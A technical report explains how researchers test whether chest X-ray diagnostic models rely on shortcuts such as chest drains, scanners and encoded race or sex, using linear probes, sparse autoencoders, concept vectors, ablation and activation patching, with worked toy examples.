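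A training experiment gives further evidence that shortcuts leave traces in a network's intermediate layers. The team trained a "teacher" network on a small, clean part of the data, then trained a "student" on the remaining, contaminated data while pushing its outputs towards the teacher's. Matching only the final outputs left a sensitivity difference of 0.66 for the fixed square. When the student also had to match the teacher's probes at five intermediate layers, the difference fell to 0.08.

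These curves come from an extreme case in which the cue predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Real cues are less reliable, and models rely on them less. When the planted cues agreed with the diagnosis in only 75% of the training images, the sensitivity differences fell to between 0.20 and 0.45. As in the heat-map tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the comparison needed a clean network.

### Real drains and scanners in MedCLIP

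Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same patterns with real cues in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its image network, a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, and attached 17 diagnosis probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax on CXR14, and both pneumothorax and enlarged hearts on PadChest, a Spanish dataset.

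On CXR14, the final probe's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.839 overall, 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. That gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two are hard to compare. Judging by the counts in the MedCLIP study, each group seems to include healthy patients with the same drain status. If so, the drain cannot help the probe rank patients within either group, and the small gap is weak evidence about whether the probe relies on drains.

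The confidence curves were flat and close together for the first 13 blocks, then separated. Confidence rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with drains. The team considers the late rise consistent with a localised shortcut, as in the experiment with planted squares.

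But the evidence for a drain shortcut is weak. The edge of a collapsed lung is also a localised sign, so a probe that used only the lung might produce the same late rise. The higher confidence for healthy patients with drains is ambiguous too, because the measure ignores direction. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both give a confidence of 0.4, so the drain could be pushing the probe towards a false diagnosis, or the probe could be more certain that these patients are healthy. Also, the team trained only the probes on these diagnoses, so a drain shortcut could lie in the probes' weights rather than in MedCLIP. Training a probe to detect the drain itself, on data balanced by diagnosis, would have tested more directly whether MedCLIP encodes it.

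Such a probe would need better labels. Human annotators had marked drains only in images with a pneumothorax, and a network trained on their labels supplied the rest. The team inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the network had labelled drain-free. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. The labels may also mark drains that aren't there, because 46% of the test patients without a pneumothorax were labelled as having a drain, which seems high.

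The scanner result is inconclusive. PadChest images come from two manufacturers' machines, with about 34,500 training images from each, but pneumothorax was far more common on one (219 cases) than on the other (29). All the pneumothorax curves rose early, at block 3, as they had for planted noise. The curves for enlarged hearts, which were about equally common on both machines, showed no such pattern. Both results fit the idea that the model used the scanner as a diffuse shortcut for pneumothorax. But one of the test groups contained only four patients with the disease, and the images from one machine also carry an "R" marker, a localised cue.

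### Race and sex: readable, but used?

A particular concern has been whether models use the information they encode about patients' race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

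Gichoya and colleagues could not find the cue that the networks used to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the disease labels with at most 0.61. On X-rays with no finding, where disease cannot serve as a proxy for race, the networks still scored between 0.91 and 0.95. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole, so the information is spread across the X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues had reported a much lower AUROC, 0.66, on 1,296 X-rays from a single institution. Gichoya's team suspects that the difference comes from how that network was trained, but could not check without access to the data.

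Researchers trained these networks to predict race. Testing whether a diagnostic network also encodes race requires probing one trained only to detect disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) did this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using networks trained on CheXpert to detect 14 conditions. They then fitted the same kind of probe to networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the others.

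| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe gave the same result on a network trained only on everyday photographs as on the diagnostic network. Even a network with random weights preserved enough of the image for the probe to do much better than chance. The result on the diagnostic network therefore does not show that it learned anything about race from being trained to diagnose disease. An untrained network is a useful control for any probe, because it shows how much of the score comes from the image and the probe alone.

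Glocker and colleagues argue that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses the information. A network can encode two kinds of information in the same activations but use only one to compute its output. Suppose the final activation has two entries, the disease score is their sum, and race depends on their difference. The output weights are then (1, 1) and the race direction is (1, −1). A probe could identify race perfectly, but the dot product of these two vectors is 1 − 1 = 0, so removing the race component would leave every diagnosis unchanged.

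The claim that a successful probe is necessary holds best at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum. If race shifts the score, a linear probe can detect the shift there. In earlier layers, information may be stored in a form that a linear probe cannot detect but later layers can still use.

The team also examined how patients of different races were distributed along the main directions of variation in the diagnostic network's activations. They saw no obvious pattern and concluded that there was no strong evidence that the network used race. They were cautious about this conclusion because inspecting plots can miss weak links, and some statistical tests did find an association between race and the disease scores. The CheXpert network was also somewhat worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, even after the team balanced the test set for age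 and disease.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared how well six frozen networks encode 24 patient characteristics with how much disease classifiers use them. They split 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR by patient, then fitted probes for the characteristics and classifiers for disease to the networks' activations. To measure use, they subtracted the part of each activation that a characteristic could predict linearly, retrained the disease classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

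| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic for probes to detect, but it made almost no difference to the diagnoses. Heart failure was harder to detect and affected the diagnoses most, probably because it produces signs on an X-ray that overlap with the findings the classifiers were trained to detect. An auditor who ranked characteristics by probe score would have mistakenly investigated sex before heart failure.

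Kim and colleagues removed only linear information, and a non-linear classifier could still predict sex from what remained with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. Because they retrained the disease classifier after each removal, the fall in performance measures how well a new classifier can manage without the characteristic rather than how much the old one relied on it. Most of the six networks had never been trained on X-rays, so a network fine-tuned for diagnosis might behave differently.

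*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* gives more reason for concern about encoding. It found that networks trained to diagnose chest, eye and skin conditions all encoded demographic information, and linked this encoding to performance gaps between groups. However, such a gap need not come from the encoded attribute. When Kim and colleagues removed the linear trace of race, the gap in disease AUROC between racial groups fell only from 0.071 to 0.070. The ShorT method described earlier, from *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, likewise measures encoding and performance gaps separately.

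### When detectors disagree

A linear probe is one way to look for a confounder in activations. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detectors on the same final-layer activations from seven networks on CheXpert and four on MIMIC-CXR. The linear probe flagged sex in nine of these 11 cases but never flagged race or age. A detector that groups similar activations into clusters flagged sex, race and age in all 11.

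The detectors disagree partly because they measure different things. A probe tests whether a weighted sum of the model's activations can separate two groups of patients. One of the fairness detectors compares the rates at which a classifier gives each group a positive prediction, and these rates can differ simply because one group is sicker.

A linear probe can also miss a confounder that the model encodes non-linearly. Suppose an activation has two entries, which are equal (both 0 or both 1) for patients in group A and unequal for patients in group B. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear probe can separate the groups, because each entry has the same average in both. A clustering method could find four clusters, each containing patients from only one group. Cajas and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis: networks may encode sex along a single direction,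 because of visible anatomical differences, and race in a more scattered, non-linear way.

It is hard to reconcile with the other studies, in which linear probes predicted race with AUROCs of about 0.78 on CheXpert and 0.83 on MIMIC-CXR. Sample size and cut-offs may explain more of the difference. *ShortKit-ML* used 2,000 X-rays from CheXpert and about 1,300 with race labels from MIMIC-CXR, where it merged all patients who were not White into one group. It also reduced each detector's result to a yes or no, so it could miss a moderate signal that fell just below the threshold.

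A positive result can be just as misleading. On synthetic data with no difference between the groups, three of the 13 detectors reported one every time. Of the other ten, only two flagged race on MIMIC-CXR. Cajas and colleagues recommend relying on agreement between detectors, but agreement is informative only if each detector reports nothing when the groups don't differ.

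## How are internal features separated and named?

A linear probe can detect whether a model encodes chest drains only if someone has thought of drains and labelled them. An auditor with no particular cue in mind needs a list of the properties the model encodes. The individual entries of an activation don't provide this list, because under superposition each entry carries parts of several features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate the features without labels. A person or a language model then has to work out what each feature represents.

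### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two entries, but the model needs to represent three cues: a drain, a pacemaker and a text stamp. It can give each cue its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

drain = (1, 0), pacemaker = (−0.5, 0.87), text stamp = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation for an X-ray is the sum of the directions of the cues it shows, each multiplied by the cue's strength. The dot product of the activation with a cue's direction gives a reading of that cue's strength. The next layer can then set negative readings to zero, as the ReLU function does in many networks.

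| Cues in the X-ray (strength) | Activation | Readings: drain, pacemaker, stamp | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain (1) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Drain (1), pacemaker (1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Drain (1), pacemaker (0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three (1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A drain on its own projects at −0.5 onto each of the other two directions, so the threshold removes this interference and recovers the drain exactly. When a drain and a pacemaker are both present at full strength, each gets a reading of 0.5, and the drain's reading is the same as for a faint drain alone. If the pacemaker is at half strength or less, its reading drops to zero. All three cues at full strength cancel out, giving the same readings as an X-ray with none of them.

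Superposition works well only if few features are present at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Activations with more dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

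Clinical shortcuts fit these assumptions poorly because the synthetic features occurred independently, whereas a shortcut exists because a cue and a disease tend to occur together. Any method that relies on features rarely being active together will have more trouble separating a drain from a pneumothorax than a drain from a piercing.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that someone trains on the activations of a larger, frozen one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

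*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ(*h* − *b*)),

*ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*.

Here *h* is the activation, with *d* entries, and *b* is a learned list of constants that centres it. The encoder *W*ₑ takes the dot product of the centred activation with *n* directions, giving one number for each of the *n* latents. The TopK rule keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder *W*_d stores one direction per latent, and the reconstruction *ĥ* adds up the directions of the surviving latents, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts *W*ₑ, *W*_d and *b* to minimise the reconstruction loss

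‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

averaged over many activations. With the three directions above as the dictionary, *b* = 0 and *k* = 1, the activation (1, 0) becomes *z* = (1, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is exact.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels to reconstruct each activation from a few directions. This favors directions that recur across many inputs. Researchers hope that these directions match the model's features, but the loss does not guarantee it.

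Researchers choose the dictionary size *n* and the sparsity *k*. They set *n* well above *d* because they expect more features than the activation has entries; the medical SAEs described below have between about five and 64 times as many latents as entries. Making *n* larger and *k* smaller does not always help. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent. In a hospital archive, each latent would then identify a single X-ray instead of a property.

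Large dictionaries also contain dead latents, which never become active. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead in some of Gao and colleagues' experiments. The team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million.

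Several versions of the SAE appear in medical work, and they differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- The older ReLU version sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty, λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ, to the loss. The penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active.
- TopK keeps exactly *k* latents for every input.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the *B* × *k* largest values across a batch of *B* inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, so the result for one patient does not depend on who else is in the batch.
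- The Matryoshka version, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group has to do so, and the loss adds up the errors.

Sparsity can stop a general latent from responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. In a small language model, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found a latent that responded to female words and names. In a larger dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent did. By analogy, a "tube" latent in an X-ray model might not respond to chest drains. Matryoshka training nests dictionaries to reduce this problem, though reconstruction is slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*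 (2025) notes that this doesn't guarantee a second training run will find the same features.

Every SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, and that part could contain a rare clinical cue. The usual scores can make it look unimportant. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with their SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where deleting the activations scores zero, but the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

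### From a latent to a name

A trained SAE provides thousands of numbered latents without descriptions. To name one, an auditor runs many X-rays through the model and the SAE and selects those that activate the latent most strongly. A person or a language model describes what these X-rays have in common. The description then needs testing on new X-rays. A judge who is given only the description tries to pick out the X-rays that activate the latent from an equal number that do not, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

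Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated this procedure for text. They showed a language model 40 short excerpts that activated a latent and asked it to describe the latent. In a test called detection, a language model then used the description to identify which new excerpts activated the latent. A stricter test, called fuzzing, also required the model to recognise which words activated it. They estimate that describing a million latents this way would cost about $200.

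The choice of examples affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues used only the examples that activated a latent most strongly, the descriptions were concise but often failed to cover the weaker ones. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths could produce descriptions too vague to be useful. For example, a latent may respond to any tube, but if the 40 X-rays that activate it most strongly all show large drains on the left, it could be described too narrowly as "left chest drain".

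A description can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that activated at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly on an earlier test, although the latent didn't activate on most uses of the word. The negative examples, which are inputs that don't activate the latent, therefore need to include near misses. For a suspected drain latent, they should include X-rays with a pneumothorax but no drain, and X-rays with other tubes. If all the negative examples came from healthy patients, a judge given the description "pneumothorax" would score as well as one given "drain".

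Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made a language model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern. To score such descriptions, they strengthen the latent, have the model generate text, and measure how much easier it becomes to guess the description from that text.

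Doctors can name latents instead, but they may not agree. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might call "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". They recommend recording the disagreement instead of settling every case by majority vote. Few hospitals could pay for physicians to review thousands of latents.

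### What medical autoencoders have recovered

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on RAD-DINO, an image network for chest X-rays. They used about 240,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and analysed the activation that summarises the whole image. To name a latent, they gave a language model the radiologists' reports on the X-rays that most activated that latent. For a new X-ray, the language model wrote a report using only the descriptions of the latents that the X-ray activated.

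The quality of these reports indirectly tests the names. RadFact checks the sentences of a generated report against the radiologist's report, and vice versa. On this measure, the SAE-based reports scored 37.2, about the same as the 36.9 of CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans. Copying the report of the most similar training image scored 30.0, and MAIRA-2, a specialised report-writing model, scored 50.4. The descriptions therefore carry information about the images, though less than a specialised model can extract.

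Abdulaal and colleagues also changed individual latents and used an image generator to produce an X-ray from the altered activation. Strengthening the "pacemaker" latent added a pacemaker to the image and weakening it removed one, and they report a similar result for an enlarged heart. These edits are better evidence for a latent's name than a set of matching examples, although the paper shows them for only two latents.

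The dictionary also includes latents for body piercings and for X-rays with inverted brightness. Zech and colleagues had noticed the inversion at Mount Sinai only by chance.

But naming latents from reports can miss shortcuts, because radiologists describe the patient and have little reason to mention a text stamp or scanner noise. If a latent responds to a stamp used only in intensive care, the language model will read reports on very sick patients and may well name the latent after their diseases, which would make it look like legitimate medical evidence. Showing the images to the person or model that writes the description avoids this particular problem.

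Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, did use the images. They studied the final layer of MedCLIP, the model in which Pedersen and colleagues had looked for a drain shortcut. They trained a ReLU SAE on CheXpert with 8,192 latents, 16 times the 512 entries in the layer's activation. The reconstructions explained 98% of the variance in the activations, and 30% of the latents were dead. MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, used the X-rays that most activated the latents to describe them. The researchers then gave it the detection test.

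Descriptions reached an accuracy above 70% for 21 latents, but for only two of MedCLIP's original entries. The best description, of a severe build-up of fluid in the lungs with trapped air, reached 82%. However, the SAE offered 16 times as many candidates, and a smaller share of them passed 70%: 0.26% of its 8,192 latents, compared with 0.39% of the 512 original entries. With thousands of candidates, some descriptions may also pass by luck if each test uses few images. When the team measured how far each latent concentrates on a single diagnosis, the latents were only slightly more specific than the original entries, with an average entropy of 2.25 compared with 2.38, where lower is better.

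One of the 21 latents is directly relevant to the chest-drain problem. MedGemma described it as "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place", with an accuracy of 73%. (Subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin.) An auditor would want separate latents for the collapsed lung and the tubes. An SAE might merge them because, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues explain, one combined latent can represent two features that often occur together while using less of the sparsity budget. The SAE may have merged them here, or the latent may respond to only one of the two, with MedGemma listing everything it detected in the images. The detection test can distinguish these possibilities only if it includes patients with tubes and no pneumothorax, and patients with a pneumothorax and no tubes.

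The largest of these image studies used CT and MRI scans instead of chest X-rays. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 scans. They trained Matryoshka SAEs with the BatchTopK rule on the embeddings (the activations that summarise an image) of BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one. As a control, they repeated the work on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

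Wesp and colleagues tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity for each network. For each combination, they measured R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that the reconstruction explains, and the AUROC for classifying the anatomy in the image from the latents instead of the embedding. The AUROCs for the two trained networks are derived from the percentages they report.

| Network | R² across the 32 settings | AUROC with the full embedding | Best AUROC with the latents |
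|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | 0.82 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | 0.85 |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | – | 0.65 |

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's latents are meaningful. An SAE could reconstruct the embeddings of the random control network with an R² of up to 0.915, although those embeddings contained little usable information about anatomy. DINOv3 had lower R² values than BiomedParse but slightly better classification.

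With only ten latents, the BiomedParse classifier kept 87.8% of the AUROC of the full embedding, and the DINOv3 classifier kept 82.4%. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the full BiomedParse embedding's 0.907. Measured from 0.5 upwards, the ten BiomedParse latents kept about 73% of the performance, which is still a lot for ten numbers compared with 1,536 in the full embedding.

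The team named the 100 latents in each network whose most strongly activating images agreed best on the organs they showed. MedGemma described each latent from five varied images and their metadata, and a separate run of the model then had to choose the right description from five candidates. It ranked the right one first for 70 of the BiomedParse latents and 83 of the DINOv3 latents, where guessing would give 20. This test is easier than detection because the second run used the same images that had produced the description, and the wrong answers came from other latents, which could concern a different part of the body.

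The descriptions covered scan type, image plane, anatomy and demographics. Scan type and demographics are potential confounders, and the SAE found them without labels for either. However, the dataset excludes pathological cases, so the study can't show whether an SAE would separate such properties from signs of disease.

All three studies produced readable features, but none shows which features a model uses to make a diagnosis. The two toy models from the start of the report had identical activations but used different cues, so an SAE would find the same latents in both, including one for the drain. The ten-latent result also does not show that an existing classifier uses those latents, only that a new one can work with them. Metzger and colleagues describe SAEs as tools for auditing a trained model and generating hypotheses about how it might fail, and say that SAEs cannot establish that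 a recommendation is correct or safe.

### Starting from a concept

An auditor who already has a concept in mind can use a concept activation vector instead of a dictionary. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with two sets of images supplied by the user, one showing the concept and one chosen at random. A linear probe learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer, and its weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector *v*.

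Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), goes a step further than a probe by asking how the output responds. For each image of a given class, it calculates the directional derivative

*S* = ∇*s*(*h*) · *v*,

where *s*(*h*) is the score for the class as a function of the activation. If *S* is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. If 90% of pneumothorax images have a positive *S* for "drain", the TCAV score is 0.9.

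The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each patient's derivative, not its size. At the last layer, where the diagnostic score is a weighted sum with weights *w*, the derivative along the concept vector *v* is *w*·*v* for every patient, so the TCAV score is 1 or 0 (unless *w*·*v* is exactly zero), even if the effect is tiny. A vector fitted to two random sets of images would also score 1 or 0, so a single high score is weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

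For this reason, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues refit the vector, typically 500 times, with different random images and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors fitted to pairs of random sets, whose average score is often close to 0.5 but need not be. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses a similar comparison, with 20 runs per concept and 60 to 100 images in each concept set.

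The user mainly has to supply images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used as few as 30 for some everyday concepts, collected with a search engine. Medical concepts usually take more work. In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024), the user has to provide images with and without the concept. As with any probe, the two sets should be balanced on the diagnosis, or the vector for "drain" will point partly towards pneumothorax.

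Concept relevance propagation needs no example images from the user. It starts from a single prediction and divides the diagnostic score among the components of the last layer according to how much each contributed. It then divides each share among the components of the previous layer, and so on back to the pixels. By keeping only the share that passes through one component, such as a channel of a convolutional network, it produces a heat map for that component. An auditor could then see that one component responds to the tube and another to the edge of the lung, even where an ordinary heat map would merge them.

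The user needs access to the model's weights and rules for dividing the score that suit the model's architecture. The components are unnamed, so someone has to interpret them, usually by looking at the images in which each contributed most. If the components are the network's own channels, a single channel may mix several properties because of superposition. Each component's share of the score also depends on the chosen rules, so an auditor should still change the component inside the model and check whether the diagnosis changes.

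## Does the diagnosis depend on a given feature or circuit?

An auditor tests whether a model uses a feature it encodes by changing the feature inside the model and checking whether the diagnostic score changes. Ablation removes the feature, activation patching replaces its value with the one from another X-ray, and steering makes it stronger or weaker.

Suppose the last layer of a hypothetical pneumothorax model contains two features, each with a strength between 0 and 1. One is the drain and the other is the pleural line, the thin edge of a collapsed lung. The model computes

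*s* = 2.0 × (pleural line) + 3.0 × (drain) − 2.5

and converts *s*, the log odds of a pneumothorax, into the probability σ(*s*).

| Patient | Pleural line | Drain | *s* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Treated, drain feature removed | 0.4 | 0 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| Untreated | 0.8 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Untreated, drain feature patched in | 0.8 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
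| Healthy | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Healthy, drain feature patched in | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

For the treated patient, removing the drain feature lowers the probability from 0.79 to 0.15, although the lung has not changed. Removing the pleural line feature instead lowers it only to 0.62, so the model relies mainly on the drain here.

The untreated patient has a pleural line twice as strong but a probability of only 0.29. Ablating the drain feature does not change this, because the feature's strength is already zero. Patching the feature in raises the probability to 0.89, which shows that the model misses the patient because there is no drain. An auditor who tested untreated patients by ablation alone would wrongly conclude that the shortcut does not affect them.

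### What replaces the removed feature

Zero ablation sets the feature's strength to 0. This is a natural value for most SAE latents, which are inactive on most inputs. But an attention head's output may never be zero in normal use, so later layers may react to the unusual value as well as to the missing information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider mean ablation slightly more principled.

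Mean ablation replaces a value with its average over a dataset, so the result depends on the dataset. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays described earlier, 98 show a drain. Substituting the average strength of 0.098 lowers the treated patient's probability to 0.20. If the auditor averages only over patients with a pneumothorax, 80% of whom have a drain, the probability falls only to 0.67, and the same model appears to depend much less on the drain.

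Resample ablation replaces the value with that of another patient chosen at random, and repeats this many times. Every substituted value is therefore one that a real patient has, unlike a drain value of 0.098. In the set of 1,000, about one draw in ten leaves the treated patient at 0.79, and the rest lower the result to 0.15. The combinations can still be unusual, such as a drain in a patient whose lung never collapsed.

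The auditor also has to remove the right direction, and a linear probe may not find it. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first contains the drain signal plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. A probe will subtract the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But a drain changes only the first entry. Ablating along the probe's direction turns a drain signal of (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), so a model that uses only the first entry keeps half of the signal.

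Another way to find a cue's direction is to subtract the average activation without the cue from the average activation with it, while balancing other factors such as the diagnosis. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* compared this method with a probe on bird photographs in which the background was a shortcut. Classifiers trained to ignore the difference between the averages reached a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for those trained to ignore the probe's direction.

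Removing almost anything from a network can disturb it a little, so the auditor needs a comparison, such as the effect of removing other latents of similar strength. The random patches in DeGrave and colleagues' image edits served the same purpose.

### Copying a feature, or changing its dose

*PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching as an experiment with two inputs and three runs. The auditor runs the model on a source X-ray with a drain, saves its activations, and then runs the model on a target X-ray without one. The third run repeats the second, but the auditor replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the source. If the score moves towards the source's score, the replaced activation was sufficient to change the output. Repeating this for each layer, head and position shows where the network carries the information.

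Copying the activation in the opposite direction, from an X-ray without a drain into one with a drain, tests whether the activation is necessary for the high score. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can produce different results.

Patching detects only the parts of the model that process a difference between the two inputs. X-rays from two patients may differ in age, scanner and lung disease as well as in whether a chest drain is present, and the patch may carry information about any of these differences. A better pair is an X-ray with a chest drain and a copy in which plausible tissue replaces the drain.

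The choice of output measure also matters. If an intervention lowers the treated patient's score from 1.3 to 0.1, the probability falls from 0.79 to 0.52, but the predicted label stays the same. Several components usually contribute to a prediction, and intervening on any one of them may not change the label. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer a continuous measure when searching for a circuit, such as the difference between the scores for two answers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the log odds are such a measure.

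Steering shows how the output changes with a feature's strength. In the toy model, the probability rises from 0.08 to 0.27 when the healthy patient's drain feature is raised from 0 to 0.5, and to 0.62 when it is raised to 1. A graded response like this is harder to attribute to accidental damage than the result of a single ablation. A strength of 3 would push the probability above 0.99, but no real X-ray produces that strength, so the result would show little about real patients. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs at every layer of the image network in CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with captions, which makes latents at any depth available for steering.

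### A gradient shortcut

Ablating 10,000 latents one at a time requires 10,000 extra runs for every X-ray. A gradient can estimate all of these effects at once.

Let *h* be the activation at one layer, *z* the strength of a latent, *d* its direction and *s*(*h*) the diagnostic score. The SAE writes *h* as a sum that includes *z* × *d*, so removing the latent changes *h* to *h* − *zd*. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

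*s*(*h* − *zd*) ≈ *s*(*h*) − *z*⟨∇*s*(*h*), *d*⟩,

where ∇*s*(*h*) is the gradient of the score and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Rearranging gives the fall in the score caused by the ablation:

*s*(*h*) − *s*(*h* − *zd*) ≈ *z*⟨∇*s*, *d*⟩ = *A*.

One backward pass computes ∇*s*, and each latent then needs only a dot product and a multiplication. The derivative in TCAV is the same dot product without the factor *z*.

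In the toy model, the treated patient's *A* is 1 × 3.0 = 3.0 for the drain and 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 for the pleural line. Both match the exact effect of ablation because the score is a weighted sum. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* lists *A* as "gradient × input", alongside deletion, resampling and several other measures. It proves that for a weighted sum, all these measures are zero under the same condition, which is that the output weights have no component along the feature's direction.

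The gradient estimate is less accurate when the output does not change linearly with the feature's strength. Suppose the auditor uses the probability instead of the log odds, for a patient with both features at full strength. The probability falls from 0.92 to 0.38 without the drain, a drop of 0.55. The gradient estimate is only 0.21, because the probability curve is nearly flat at 0.92. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several strengths between zero and *z*.

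Like zero ablation, *A* misses the score's dependence on a drain when no drain is present. For the untreated patient, the drain's strength is zero, so *A* is zero, but the slope ⟨∇*s*, *d*⟩ is still 3.0. Reporting the slope alongside *A* would show that the score would respond if a drain appeared.

### Two copies of the same cue

Now suppose the model computes the drain feature twice and uses the larger value:

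*s* = 2.0 × (pleural line) + 3.0 × max(drain₁, drain₂) − 2.5.

For the treated patient, both copies equal 1. Removing either one leaves the probability at 0.79, because the other takes its place. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.15. An auditor who ablates one feature at a time would find no effect and might clear a model that depends heavily on drains.

Patching reveals the dependence, because copying either drain feature into the model's run on the healthy patient raises the probability from 0.08 to 0.62. Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, the model would use the smaller of the two values. Removing either copy would then lower the treated patient's probability to 0.15, but patching only one copy into the healthy patient's run would have no effect. An auditor who doesn't know which arrangement the model uses should test both removal and patching.

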